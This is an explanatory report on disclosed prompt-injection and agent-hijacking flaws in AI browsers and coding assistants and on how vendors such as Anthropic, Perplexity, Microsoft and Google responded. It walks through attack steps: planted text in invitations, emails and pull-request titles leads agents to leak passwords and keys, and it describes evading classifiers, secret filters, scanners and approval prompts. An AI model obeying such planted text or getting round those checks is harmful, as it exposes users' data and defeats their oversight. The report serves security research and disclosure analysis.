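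Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and released a fix the same day, but Brave retested it on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 11 August, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published on 20 August. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

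Chaikin and Sahib do not say what Perplexity changed. Since the fix passed one round of tests and failed the next, it may well have made the model less likely to obey such text without limiting what the agent could do. They recommend such limits. They want browsers to keep an agent's powers out of ordinary browsing, since summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't require access to email, and to ask the user before any sensitive action.

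Perplexity quickly acknowledged the flaw and patched it repeatedly, which is good evidence that it was real, even though Brave competes with Perplexity and had an interest in publicising it.

### A calendar invitation and the user's own files

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes another attack on Comet, which began with a calendar invitation to a job interview. Researchers at the security company Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025.

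1. The invitation shows ordinary details at the top. Below a long stretch of blank lines, it contains planted text that imitates a button and also copies the format of Comet's own internal reminders to its model.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting. The planted text claims that the normal button is broken and sends the agent to the attacker's website, which Comet opens in the background.
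3. The website presents the next steps as a treasure hunt, partly in Hebrew, because the researchers had found that a change of language helped them get past Comet's safeguards. A button on the page leads to the user's own disk, which browsers can display through addresses that begin with "file://".
4. The agent searches the folders, opens a file of passwords and loads an address on the attacker's server with the contents attached.

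The passwords were dummies. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had left, and in another it gave no warning. Zenity Labs calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the user never clicks on anything from the attacker, though the user still has to ask Comet to accept the invitation.

The researchers practised on two of their own Google accounts, rewriting the invitation until it worked with many different user requests. A criminal could do the same and then need only one attempt against the real victim, which makes a low success rate per attempt less reassuring. Zenity Labs describes this testing as noisy, so a vendor might notice it.

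Perplexity received the report through Bugcrowd, an intermediary similar to HackerOne. Bugcrowd changed the rating to P1, its highest severity, 30 days after the report, and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw after 43 days, on 4 December. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. The researchers got around it within four days, because it blocked addresses beginning with "file://" but not the same addresses with a prefix that makes a browser show a page's source code. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and the researchers confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity (2026) announced the findings on 3 March.

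The final fix is a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening the user's local files, whatever its model outputs. Users can still open these files in Comet themselves. The January bypass shows that such a rule can also be bypassed, although a retest could show whether Perplexity had fixed that flaw. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often, which Zenity Labs considers useful but weaker.

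CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* also describes a related attack on the user's password manager. If the user was signed in to it, a hijacked Comet could change settings and passwords or extract secrets, all without opening a file on the disk.

### Files uploaded through Claude's own service

Three days after Zenity's report to Perplexity, security researcher Johann Rehberger sent Anthropic a report about its Claude assistant. Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had recently allowed that code to use the network. The default setting permitted only a short list of sites, mostly for downloading software, but the list included Anthropic's own API. *Claude Pirate*, an article on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how an attacker could use the API.

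1. The user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted text.
2. Claude searches the user's past conversations, a feature Anthropic had also just introduced, and saves the latest one as a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic's file-storage service. The code uses the attacker's access key, so the file arrives in the attacker's account.

Each upload could carry 30 megabytes, and the attacker could repeat it. SecurityWeek notes that the attack works only when network access is on, which was the default for certain plans. Rehberger reports that the attack succeeded on the first try, when he was not recording, and then failed for some time because Claude treated the visible access key as suspicious. It worked again after he surrounded the harmful code with a lot of harmless code.

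Rehberger submitted the report through HackerOne on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed it an hour later. Anthropic replied that the programme's policy explicitly excluded the issue, which it classed as a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He argued that the flaw lay in the default network settings, and that Anthropic could fix it by letting the sandbox connect only to the signed-in user's account.

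On 30 October, Rehberger updated the article to say Anthropic had confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic blamed the closure on a problem in its process. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* gives the same account of the reversal. Anthropic changed its position after Rehberger published, but that doesn't prove publicity was the cause.

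The process-error explanation is plausible because Anthropic had treated a similar report from Rehberger quite differently. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw he reported on 26 May 2025, in which a hijacked coding agent leaked data through internet address lookups, using commands it could run without asking the user for permission. Anthropic triaged that report quickly, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2025-55284. Both attacks used planted text to send private data over a route that a default setting allowed. The person doing triage apparently saw the Claude Code flaw as an overly broad list of permitted commands, and the other as a model being manipulated.

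The upload route still worked after Anthropic accepted the report. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same kind of upload from the new product. The victim connected a folder of real-estate documents and added an instruction file found online that contained hidden text. Cowork then sent a loan estimate, with financial details and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account without asking for approval. At least 68 days after Rehberger reported his flaw, PromptArmor described it as acknowledged but not fixed.

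The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route, although that model was known to resist injections better. Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor cited that warning as its reason for publishing at once, arguing that if Anthropic expected users to protect themselves, they needed to know what an attack looked like.

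### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. Although it doesn't click around a screen, it has a weakness similar to that of computer-use agents, because anyone can add to the material it searches by emailing the employee. Researchers at Aim Security found a way to exploit this and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that they disclosed several versions of the attack to Microsoft.

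Microsoft had several safeguards in place. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) explains how the attack got past each of them.

1. A classifier screened incoming content for injections. The attacker's email looked like an ordinary message, and the classifier let it through.
2. Another safeguard dealt with links that could carry data to outside sites. It recognised links written in the usual way, but not a style that puts the address in a separate part of the text. With these two steps, an attacker could get Copilot to display a link with private data in its address, but the user still had to click on it.
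3. The attacker replaced the link with an image, which the browser loads without a click.
4. The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of them, a Microsoft domain for its Teams service, could pass the request on to the attacker.

Only the failure of the classifier was specific to AI. The other three gaps were in conventional software, where an engineer can write and test an exact rule. Even so, the repair took months. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, according to The Decoder. Aim said the whole process took five months, and it waited until the risks were gone before publishing on 11 June.

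Microsoft said that no customers had been affected and that customers did not need to do anything, because it had updated its own servers. Outsiders cannot check whether any customers were affected, although Microsoft was in the best position to find out. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, and Aim told SC Media (*Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) that its CVSS score was 9.3, or "critical". The CVE record, as listed by GCVE, gives no version number for the affected product, so customers could not use it to tell whether their copy of Copilot was safe.

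### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

In July 2026, the security company Manifold published two flaws in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension accepted instructions from the claude.ai website without properly checking who was sending them, a weakness that earlier reports had also described.

In December 2025, Koi showed that a hostile website could run its own code on part of claude.ai and send Claude a prompt from there. Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the flaw in 20 days. On 27 April 2026, LayerX reported that any other extension in the user's browser, even one with no special permissions, could also run code on claude.ai and send Claude prompts. The researchers used this to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, and to email out a summary of the user's last five messages and then delete the evidence. When Claude asked for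 approval, their code kept sending "yes" until Claude accepted it. When Claude refused to share a file, they changed the "Share" button's label to something harmless and asked Claude to click it.

Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the issue and would remove the affected code. According to LayerX, the 6 May update instead kept that code and added an approval step. LayerX's researchers bypassed this step by starting Claude in the mode that acts without asking.

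Anthropic also stopped websites from writing their own prompts for Claude and limited them to nine fixed tasks. Manifold found that another extension could still start these tasks by forging a click on a button that the claude.ai site uses to introduce new users to Claude. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a program, but Claude's extension did not check this. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) summarises the criticism that Anthropic had limited the available tasks without restricting who could start them.

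Manifold's second finding was that Claude started without any permission checks if the web address of its side panel contained a certain setting. A warning banner appeared only afterwards.

Manifold reported both flaws on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both, for reasons given in The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic closed the report on forged clicks because an earlier report already covered the underlying problem and, in its words, "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the report on the side panel as informative because only the extension itself used that setting, for tasks that the user had already told it to run unattended.

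The reason for closing the side-panel report is accurate, since Manifold had no way to reach the setting from outside. But Manifold worried that a future bug might expose it. That worry was reasonable, because LayerX had got past the May update partly by interfering with how the side panel started.

The reason for closing the other report is harder to reconcile with later events, because the internal report that was supposed to cover the fix was marked resolved before 9 June, yet Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80 on 7 July. That was eight releases after the version it had reported. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 itself and found the same thing. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch, and there was no CVE or public reply from the company. "Resolved" could have meant that a fix was on its way or that Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining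 risk.

There is a case for accepting the flaw. The victim must already have installed a malicious extension that can run on claude.ai and, in the default mode, must also approve the task. Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 in that mode and at 9.6 when the user had told Claude to act without asking. Manifold demonstrated the forged click, not the theft of anyone's mail, and the attacker could choose only among tasks that Anthropic had written. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one of these tasks, which finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links. An attacker triggering that task would be unwelcome but would do little harm. But Manifold's proposed fix was a single line of code, so Anthropic would have gained little by waiting.

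Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August (GadgetBond, *Claude in Chrome is out of beta*, 2026). Attacks from other extensions have continued to appear. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a September demonstration that affected five products, including Claude's extension. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension that controlled claude.ai could run commands on the user's computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature that Anthropic is retiring.

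### A link that built its own agent

ChatGPT's Agent Builder lets employees create agents by describing them in a chat. The agents can use a company's email, files and messaging, and can run on a schedule. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a link could supply the description instead of the employee. They named the attack AgentForger and published its steps.

1. An employee clicks a link in an email. The link leads to the real ChatGPT site but has the attacker's instructions in its address.
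2. The Agent Builder opens under the employee's login and submits the instructions automatically, as if the employee had typed them.
3. It creates an agent and attaches accounts such as Outlook or Slack that the employee had connected earlier. It also turns off the requirement to approve the agent's actions in Outlook.
4. It publishes the agent and runs a preview. The preview is not a rehearsal, because it acts on the employee's real accounts.
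5. The agent then runs every five minutes. It looks for emails from the attacker, does what they say and emails back the results.

Once live, the agent kept running even if the employee closed the page. The attack worked only if the victim was signed in, had access to the Agent Builder and had already connected at least one account. Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), says more broadly that any organisation using these agents was exposed.

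This case is only loosely a prompt injection. It most closely resembles cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a link or page makes a victim's browser send a command to a site where the victim is signed in. Websites normally prevent this by checking that the user meant to send the command, but the Agent Builder did not check. Zenity also blames a design choice more specific to AI, which lets an agent's safeguards be switched off through the same chat that describes its job.

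Zenity reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted it the next day and fixed it on 8 June. Zenity published on 23 July.

Zenity Labs does not describe the fix. The simplest one would be to stop the builder from submitting instructions taken from a link. That would block this attack, but an attacker could still trick an employee into pasting the instructions in, as in Anthropic's internal phishing test. A simple remedy may help explain OpenAI's speed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Manifold's forged click had one too. The two companies may have judged the urgency differently, because the attack on OpenAI needed only one click on a genuine ChatGPT link, while Manifold's required a malicious extension.

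### How long the fixes took

The table gives the number of days from the private report to each later event. A range means the sources give only a month or a latest possible date. The table includes LayerX's report because Anthropic's answer to Manifold depended on it.

| Case and date of report | Vendor's first reply | First fix | Fix confirmed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Chaikin and Sahib, 25 July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 19, but later tests found it incomplete | 26 |
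| Comet, Zenity Labs, 22 October 2025 | 43 | 93 | 114 | 132 |
| Claude file theft, Embrace The Red, 25 October 2025 | Closed in an hour, accepted after 5 days | None by day 68 | None by day 68 | 0–5 |
| EchoLeak, January 2025 | Not stated | 60–119 | 90–161 | 131–161 |
| Claude for Chrome, LayerX, 27 April 2026 | 1 | 9 | None; the researchers got around it | Not stated |
| Claude for Chrome, Manifold, 21 May 2026 | 1 | None by day 54 | None by day 54 | 47–54 |
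| Agent Builder, Zenity Labs, 4 June 2026 | 1 | 4 | Not stated | 49 |

Time to fix depends heavily on which fix is counted. Perplexity's first fix in response to Brave took two days, the fastest in the table, ahead of OpenAI's four. There is no figure for how long Perplexity took to produce a fix that lasted. A vendor could truthfully advertise the two days even though the flaw still existed after it was made public.

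The time to fix also depends on the starting date. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw within three days, while Zenity says four, apparently because SecurityWeek counts from the day OpenAI accepted the report. Perplexity issued its first fix for the invitation attack 93 days after the report and 50 days after acknowledging it, so counting from acknowledgement makes a vendor that responds slowly to reports look faster.

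The time to a confirmed fix is usually the most useful figure for users, because they are exposed until then. But Brave's confirmation on day 19 turned out to be wrong. Zenity's confirmation on day 114 is more convincing, because Perplexity had by then removed the agent's access to local files entirely.

Researchers also varied in how long they waited to publish. Zenity's original 90-day deadline expired on 20 January 2026, three days before Perplexity's first fix. Zenity extended the deadline to 120 days after finding the bypass, and eventually waited 132. Aim waited about five months for Microsoft. Manifold published within 54 days and Rehberger within five, both after Anthropic had closed their reports. With so few cases the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with researchers waiting for vendors who are working on a fix and seeing no reason to wait for those who say none is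 needed. A vendor that mistakenly closes a valid report may therefore lose most of the time it would have had to fix the flaw before it became public.

Payments are the largest gap in these records. Brave, LayerX, Rehberger and Zenity do not mention being paid, though they may have been. Bug bounty programs usually pay nothing for reports they close as duplicate or informative, as happened with Manifold's. This gives a researcher who disagrees with the decision another reason to go public.

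### Who publishes these cases

Aim, Koi, LayerX, Manifold, PromptArmor and Zenity all sell security products, and Brave makes a rival browser. These commercial interests affect the language of their reports more than the facts. Names such as AgentForger and phrases such as "zero-click" help a report attract attention, and a press release may leave out conditions that the technical article states. The basic facts are more reliable, because the AI vendors accepted most of these reports and changed their products in response. Most news articles repeat the researchers' account, so they add less confirmation than their number suggests.

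The vendors' side is less well documented than the researchers'. Microsoft made a public statement about EchoLeak, but most of what is publicly known about what Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity said comes from the researchers who dealt with them. A company may have had reasons for a delay that it never explained, such as a fix that broke something else.

These cases also cannot show how long a typical fix takes. Researchers tend to publish when an attack is striking or a vendor has behaved especially well or badly, so routine reports with routine fixes are less likely to appear. If a vendor finds a flaw through its own testing and fixes it on its own servers, there may be no report at all, and some of the fastest fixes are probably of this kind. Some of the worst outcomes may also go unpublished, because a vendor rejected a valid report and the researcher gave up.

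## The same flaw reported to several vendors

The cases in the previous section are hard to compare because each vendor was dealing with a different flaw. When a researcher finds that one idea works on several companies' products and reports it to all of them, more of any difference in the outcome comes from the vendor. Four such sets of reports became public between April and September 2026. They involved 13 companies, counting GitHub as part of its owner, Microsoft, and only Anthropic was involved in all four.

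### Comment and Control

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, strangers can usually open an "issue" to report a problem or a "pull request" to propose a change. A service called GitHub Actions can run programs automatically when someone does either, and some projects use it to have an AI agent review the changes or deal with the issues.

Security researcher Aonan Guan found that text in pull requests and issues could make these agents reveal a project's passwords and access keys. Guan published the attack on 15 April 2026 and named it Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hacked machines. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces Guan's post, which begins with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool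 that checks proposed changes for security flaws.

1. The attacker opens a pull request with planted text in its title.
2. GitHub Actions starts the review tool, which copies the title directly into the model's prompt.
3. Claude follows the planted text and lists the programs running on the machine, along with their settings. The settings include the project's Anthropic key and a GitHub access token.
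4. Claude presents the list as a security finding, and the tool posts it on the pull request, where the attacker can read it.

Opening the pull request starts the review, so nobody on the project has to prompt the agent. The keys also appear in a log that project members seldom check.

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the idea on two other products. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues, publicly posted its own access key after reading text planted in an issue.

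GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. It writes code to resolve an issue, but only after someone assigns the issue to it. GitHub had also added three safeguards outside the model: a filter that hid secrets from the commands the agent ran, a scanner that looked for access tokens in the agent's code before publication, and a firewall that allowed only approved sites. Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the person assigning it saw only a harmless request. The agent could still read the settings of other programs on the same machine, which the filter did not protect. It encoded the stolen tokens so that the scanner would not detect them. The firewall had to allow GitHub, so the agent delivered the tokens in a pull request.

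These attacks threaten only projects that let the agents process text from strangers while they have access to secrets. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the code, but some projects override this.

The three companies responded very differently. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, or "critical", after first giving it 9.3. It paid Guan $100, blocked the one command used in the demonstration, and added security advice to the tool's documentation. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that a different command reveals the same secrets. A more robust fix would be to allow only the few commands a reviewer needs.

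Google accepted its report and paid $1,337. Guan's post does not mention any change to the product.

GitHub first closed the report it received as informative, saying that it already knew about the issue and could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, including the list of secrets that the filter was supposed to remove, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 as a thank-you. It called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

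All three companies paid, which is good evidence that the attacks were real. None issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to Claw Times. ThreatCluster gives no dates for the reports or the fixes, so the companies' speed cannot be compared.

### BioShocking

LayerX, which also reported the Claude Chrome extension flaw described earlier, tested whether a game could get an agent to reveal secrets. It named the attack BioShocking after the video game *BioShock*, whose hero has been conditioned to believe in a false reality.

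1. The user opens the attacker's page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle on it.
2. The puzzle accepts only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The agent works this out and begins to reason by the game's rules.
3. The next step of the puzzle sends the agent to an address that redirects to the user's private code on GitHub, and tells it to copy some text.
4. The agent copies login credentials, enters them in the game and wins.

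The credentials were in a test file. LayerX reports that the attack worked on five AI browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and on Claude's Chrome extension. It does not report how many attempts the attack took.

LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to the other four browser makers on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. When Mascellino (2026), *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, covered the findings on 24 June, the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not responded in almost eight months. LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in OpenAI's browser, its report to Perplexity as "Closed / ignored", and Anthropic's patch as failed.

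These labels leave out a lot. "Closed" means that someone at Perplexity made a decision, whereas "ignored" suggests that nobody did. LayerX also doesn't say what OpenAI or Anthropic changed, or how hard it tried to get around each change. If both companies had only made their models more cautious about games, one patch might have "failed" because LayerX tested it more persistently.

Perplexity did eventually fix the calendar-invitation attack, which Zenity reported two days after LayerX wrote to the company. Zenity's report may have been easier to act on because Perplexity could stop the browser's agent from opening local files. No similar rule would stop an agent from believing in a game. But Perplexity could have adopted LayerX's suggestion to ask the user before reading anything from a signed-in account.

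### BragJack

Gal Weizman of Forever Security used the name BragJack for a series of attacks on AI assistants in browsers. According to The Hacker News, part of the assistant runs inside the browser, where it can view the screen, open files or click. This part accepts commands from a single trusted web page, such as Google's Gemini site. An ordinary browser extension cannot command it, but extensions often have permission to alter web pages and network traffic. Weizman's extension used these permissions to insert code into the trusted page, and then sent commands from there.

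The attacker must first get the extension into the victim's browser. After that, the attacker's instructions reach the model through the same channel as the vendor's, so no planted text has to mislead it. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this technique, "prompt forcing", from ordinary prompt injection. It is relevant here because it gives the attacker the same control over a signed-in agent as prompt injection does.

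The attack gave the extension different powers in different products. In Chrome, the extension could read local files, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone, but could not direct the agent. In Comet, it could direct the agent and read local files and the browsing history. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could direct the agent but gained none of the other powers that Forever Security listed.

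Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000, Microsoft paid $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. The payments from Microsoft, Opera and Anthropic are the most useful to compare because the attack achieved roughly the same thing in their products, yet Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic may have paid less because it already knew about part of the problem, which LayerX and Manifold had also reported.

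Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. Trent mentions patches only from these two. Both flaws have CVEs, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the severity of Chrome's at 8.8, while Edge's received 4.2. Access to files and the camera explains some of the difference. But STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55945* (2026) lists the Edge flaw as a low-impact local information leak, which seems mild for an attack that could direct the browser's agent.

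The amounts paid to researchers also had little relation to the scores. Microsoft paid $5,000 for a flaw scored at 4.2, while Anthropic paid $100 for Comment and Control, which Anthropic itself had scored at 9.4.

### GhostApproval

*GhostApproval*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the approval prompts of coding assistants. Wiz found it by trying a decades-old trick with symbolic links. A symbolic link looks like a file but points to another file, so a program that edits the link may change the file it points to.

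1. The attacker publishes a software project. What looks like its settings file is really a link to a sensitive file on the developer's own computer, such as the list of keys that allow someone to log in remotely.
2. The project's setup instructions say to add a certain line to the settings file. The line contains the attacker's key.
3. A developer downloads the project and asks a coding assistant to follow the instructions.
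4. The assistant adds the line, and the attacker can now log in to the developer's computer without a password.

The attack worked on all six assistants that Wiz tested, but the assistants gave users different chances to stop or undo it. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked for approval, but their prompts showed the link's harmless name instead of the file it pointed to. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo the change. Augment made the change without asking for approval or offering to undo it. In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning identified the real file, but the prompt mentioned only an edit to the project's settings.

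Wiz sent its reports between 12 February and 5 March 2026 and published on 8 July. Amazon released a fix after 83 days and Google after 85. Cursor took 98 days, missing the customary 90-day deadline. Wiz describes these fixes as prompt, although making the assistant find out where a link leads before it asks for permission seems a simple change. Augment acknowledged Wiz's first report after 12 days and promised an update, but had not provided one when Wiz published. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge the report.

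Anthropic rejected the report within a day, saying the scenario fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Wiz later found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward warned users when a link led to a sensitive file. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that after an internal review it had added this warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report arrived. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as vulnerable. Both statements could be true if the first version of the warning missed the kind of edit Wiz tested. The quoted rejection does not mention a warning, so the person who handled the report may not have known about it.

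Wiz sells a product that detects this attack, and Google, one of the vendors it praises, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. These interests probably matter more for the article's tone than for its timeline, because the vendors should be able to easily dispute any errors in the dates of the fixes.

### The responses side by side

The table shows each vendor's response to the four attacks. An empty cell means the researchers did not report testing that vendor's products. Days are counted from the private report to the event named, where both dates are known. For BioShocking, the count stops on 24 June 2026. A vendor that paid for a report accepted it, but did not necessarily fix the flaw.

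| Vendor | Comment and Control | BioShocking | BragJack | GhostApproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly fixed; paid $100 | Patch failed; still open on day 149 | Paid $600 | Rejected after 1 day; later versions warn users |
| Google | Paid $1,337 | | Fixed; paid $7,000 | Fixed after 85 days |
| Microsoft, including GitHub | Rejected, then reopened; paid $500, limitation remained | | Fixed; paid $5,000 | |
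| OpenAI | | Fixed by day 237 | | |
| Perplexity | | Closed or ignored; no fix by day 247 | Paid $7,000 | |
| Amazon | | | | Fixed after 83 days |
| Cursor | | | | Fixed after 98 days |
| Augment | | | | Acknowledged after 12 days; no fix by day 146 |
| Cognition | | | | Acknowledged after 113 days; no fix by day 128 |
| Opera | | | Paid $900 | |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | | No answer by day 237 | | |

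Google accepted all three of the reports it received and fixed at least two of the flaws. Anthropic seems to have answered quickly when it answered, but none of its four responses is a clear case of accepting a report and then fixing the flaw. It also paid the least in both sets of reports with known bounties. OpenAI appears only once, which is too little to judge it by.

The reports are less comparable than the table suggests because the products differed. In Comment and Control, a stranger could start Anthropic's reviewer by opening a pull request, while Copilot started only after someone on the project assigned it the issue, so GitHub could reasonably consider its flaw less urgent. Comet gave BragJack far more power than Opera Neon did, so it is not surprising that Perplexity paid more than Opera.

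The reports may also have differed in quality. Guan discovered the attack on Claude first and later adapted it to the other products. GitHub said it could not reproduce the attack, but changed its decision after receiving more evidence. A better first report might have avoided the rejection, although GitHub had also dismissed the flaw as already known. LayerX wrote to Anthropic about three months after it wrote to the other vendors, which gave Anthropic less time before publication.

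Many programmes also group their products into tiers and pay more for flaws in the important ones. A free add-on for reviewing code might be in a low tier, or outside the normal payment rules, even if a flaw in it is critical. Anthropic's $100 payment may therefore reflect how much it valued the product rather than what it thought of the report.

The researchers also decided how to label the outcomes. Wiz lists Augment and Windsurf as "In Progress" in its summary table, but says elsewhere that both companies stopped responding. Three of the vendors listed with no answer in the BioShocking table are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and may not have had anyone assigned to read security reports. That would be a different failing from reading a valid report and rejecting it.

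Two comparisons avoid most of these problems. BragJack gave attackers similar powers in Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, but the payments differed widely. GhostApproval affected Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, which all displayed the wrong file when they prompted the user to approve an edit. Wiz reported it to all three companies within two weeks. Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability, while Anthropic said that protecting against it was the user's job.

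### Expected behaviour or a vulnerability

Anthropic argued that the user had consented twice. Claude Code asks people to confirm that they trust a folder before it starts working there, and in Wiz's test the user also approved the edit. On this view, the tool did what the user had authorized, and the mistake was trusting a hostile project.

This argument has some merit. A programmer who downloads a malicious project and runs its setup program can lose their keys without any AI being involved, and nobody would normally blame the command line. Coding agents have to edit files and run commands to be useful, and a vendor cannot check every project on the internet. If companies accepted every report in which a user trusts the wrong project, they would keep receiving them, and most would have no obvious fix.

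Wiz answers that consent depends on accurate information. A user who sees the name of a settings file and clicks "yes" has not agreed to let a stranger log in to their computer. Wiz accepts that Anthropic's position is coherent and doesn't claim to have settled the question, but says that most vendors treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since only three of the six vendors had released a fix when Wiz published.

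Wiz has the better argument about the second approval. The first prompt, about trusting the folder, appears at the start of a session, when the user may know little about the project. The later prompt is meant to let the user catch a bad edit, and it can't do that if it shows the wrong file name. Users approve most of these prompts anyway, according to Anthropic's own figures, so an inaccurate one is unlikely to make them stop and investigate. Showing the correct file name would also barely inconvenience the user.

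Comment and Control raises a harder version of the question, because the agents were reading what they were supposed to read. Guan agrees that this is not a bug in the usual sense, since a reviewer has to read pull requests and a tool that responds to issues has to read issues. Guan thinks the problem is that vendors gave the agents powerful commands and access to secrets that most of these jobs don't require. Guan compares the agents to new employees and says nobody would give an intern access to a company's live systems to sort incoming bug reports.

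That answer puts much of the responsibility on the vendor. Project owners decide whether to expose secrets to workflows that strangers can start, and Anthropic can fairly ask them not to. But Anthropic decided to start Claude without limiting which commands it could run. Anthropic also said the tool was not hardened against prompt injection, which is odd for a product that checks proposed code for security problems, since some of that code will come from attackers. Anthropic rated the flaw as critical, so it could hardly argue that the flaw was harmless.

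GitHub described the flaw as an architectural limitation, which is more convincing as an explanation for a slow fix than as a reason to reject the report. The agent and its supporting programs ran on the same machine, and separating them may require substantial engineering. However, the filter Guan found in Copilot's code shows that GitHub considered exposing these secrets unacceptable and had tried to prevent it, but missed a way they could leak.

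In the GhostApproval dispute, Anthropic and Wiz disagreed mainly about what to call the flaw, and less about what the product should do. Anthropic had independently decided to warn users about links, and described the change as "proactive security hardening". Users with the new version get the same protection whatever the company calls it. The classification matters more to the researcher, who may lose a payment if the flaw isn't classed as a vulnerability, and to users of older versions, who are then less likely to hear that they should update.

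## A survey of 264 vendors' disclosure policies

The case reports in the last two sections cover only 13 companies, and they exist because a researcher found a flaw and chose to publish it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to see what they promise to do with reports, whether or not anyone had ever reported a flaw to them. More than a third of the vendors had no channel for reports, and most of the others did not mention AI flaws.

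### How the researchers collected the policies

Piao and colleagues identified AI vendors from Gartner's product lists rather than from marketing, because many companies advertise AI that their products barely use. Gartner is a market research company whose customers use the lists when buying software. The lists covered nine categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. Removing duplicates left 264 companies.

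The researchers looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on three bug bounty platforms, through web searches, and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact. They found 168 policies, some of which were only an email address. They may have missed a few, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed those too.

The team sorted the text of each policy into 15 elements, such as which products are in scope, what the vendor pays and how soon it promises to reply. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, the team also divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two team members independently labelled the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 out of 1).

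Piao and colleagues traced changes to the policies using old versions from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Such changes remained rare until 2023, but at least 20 companies made them in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. The paper reports that Asana began accepting prompt injections in 2020, but that date looks doubtful. It is about two years before the term became popular, and the paper gives the month as March in one place and June in another.

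### What the vendors publish

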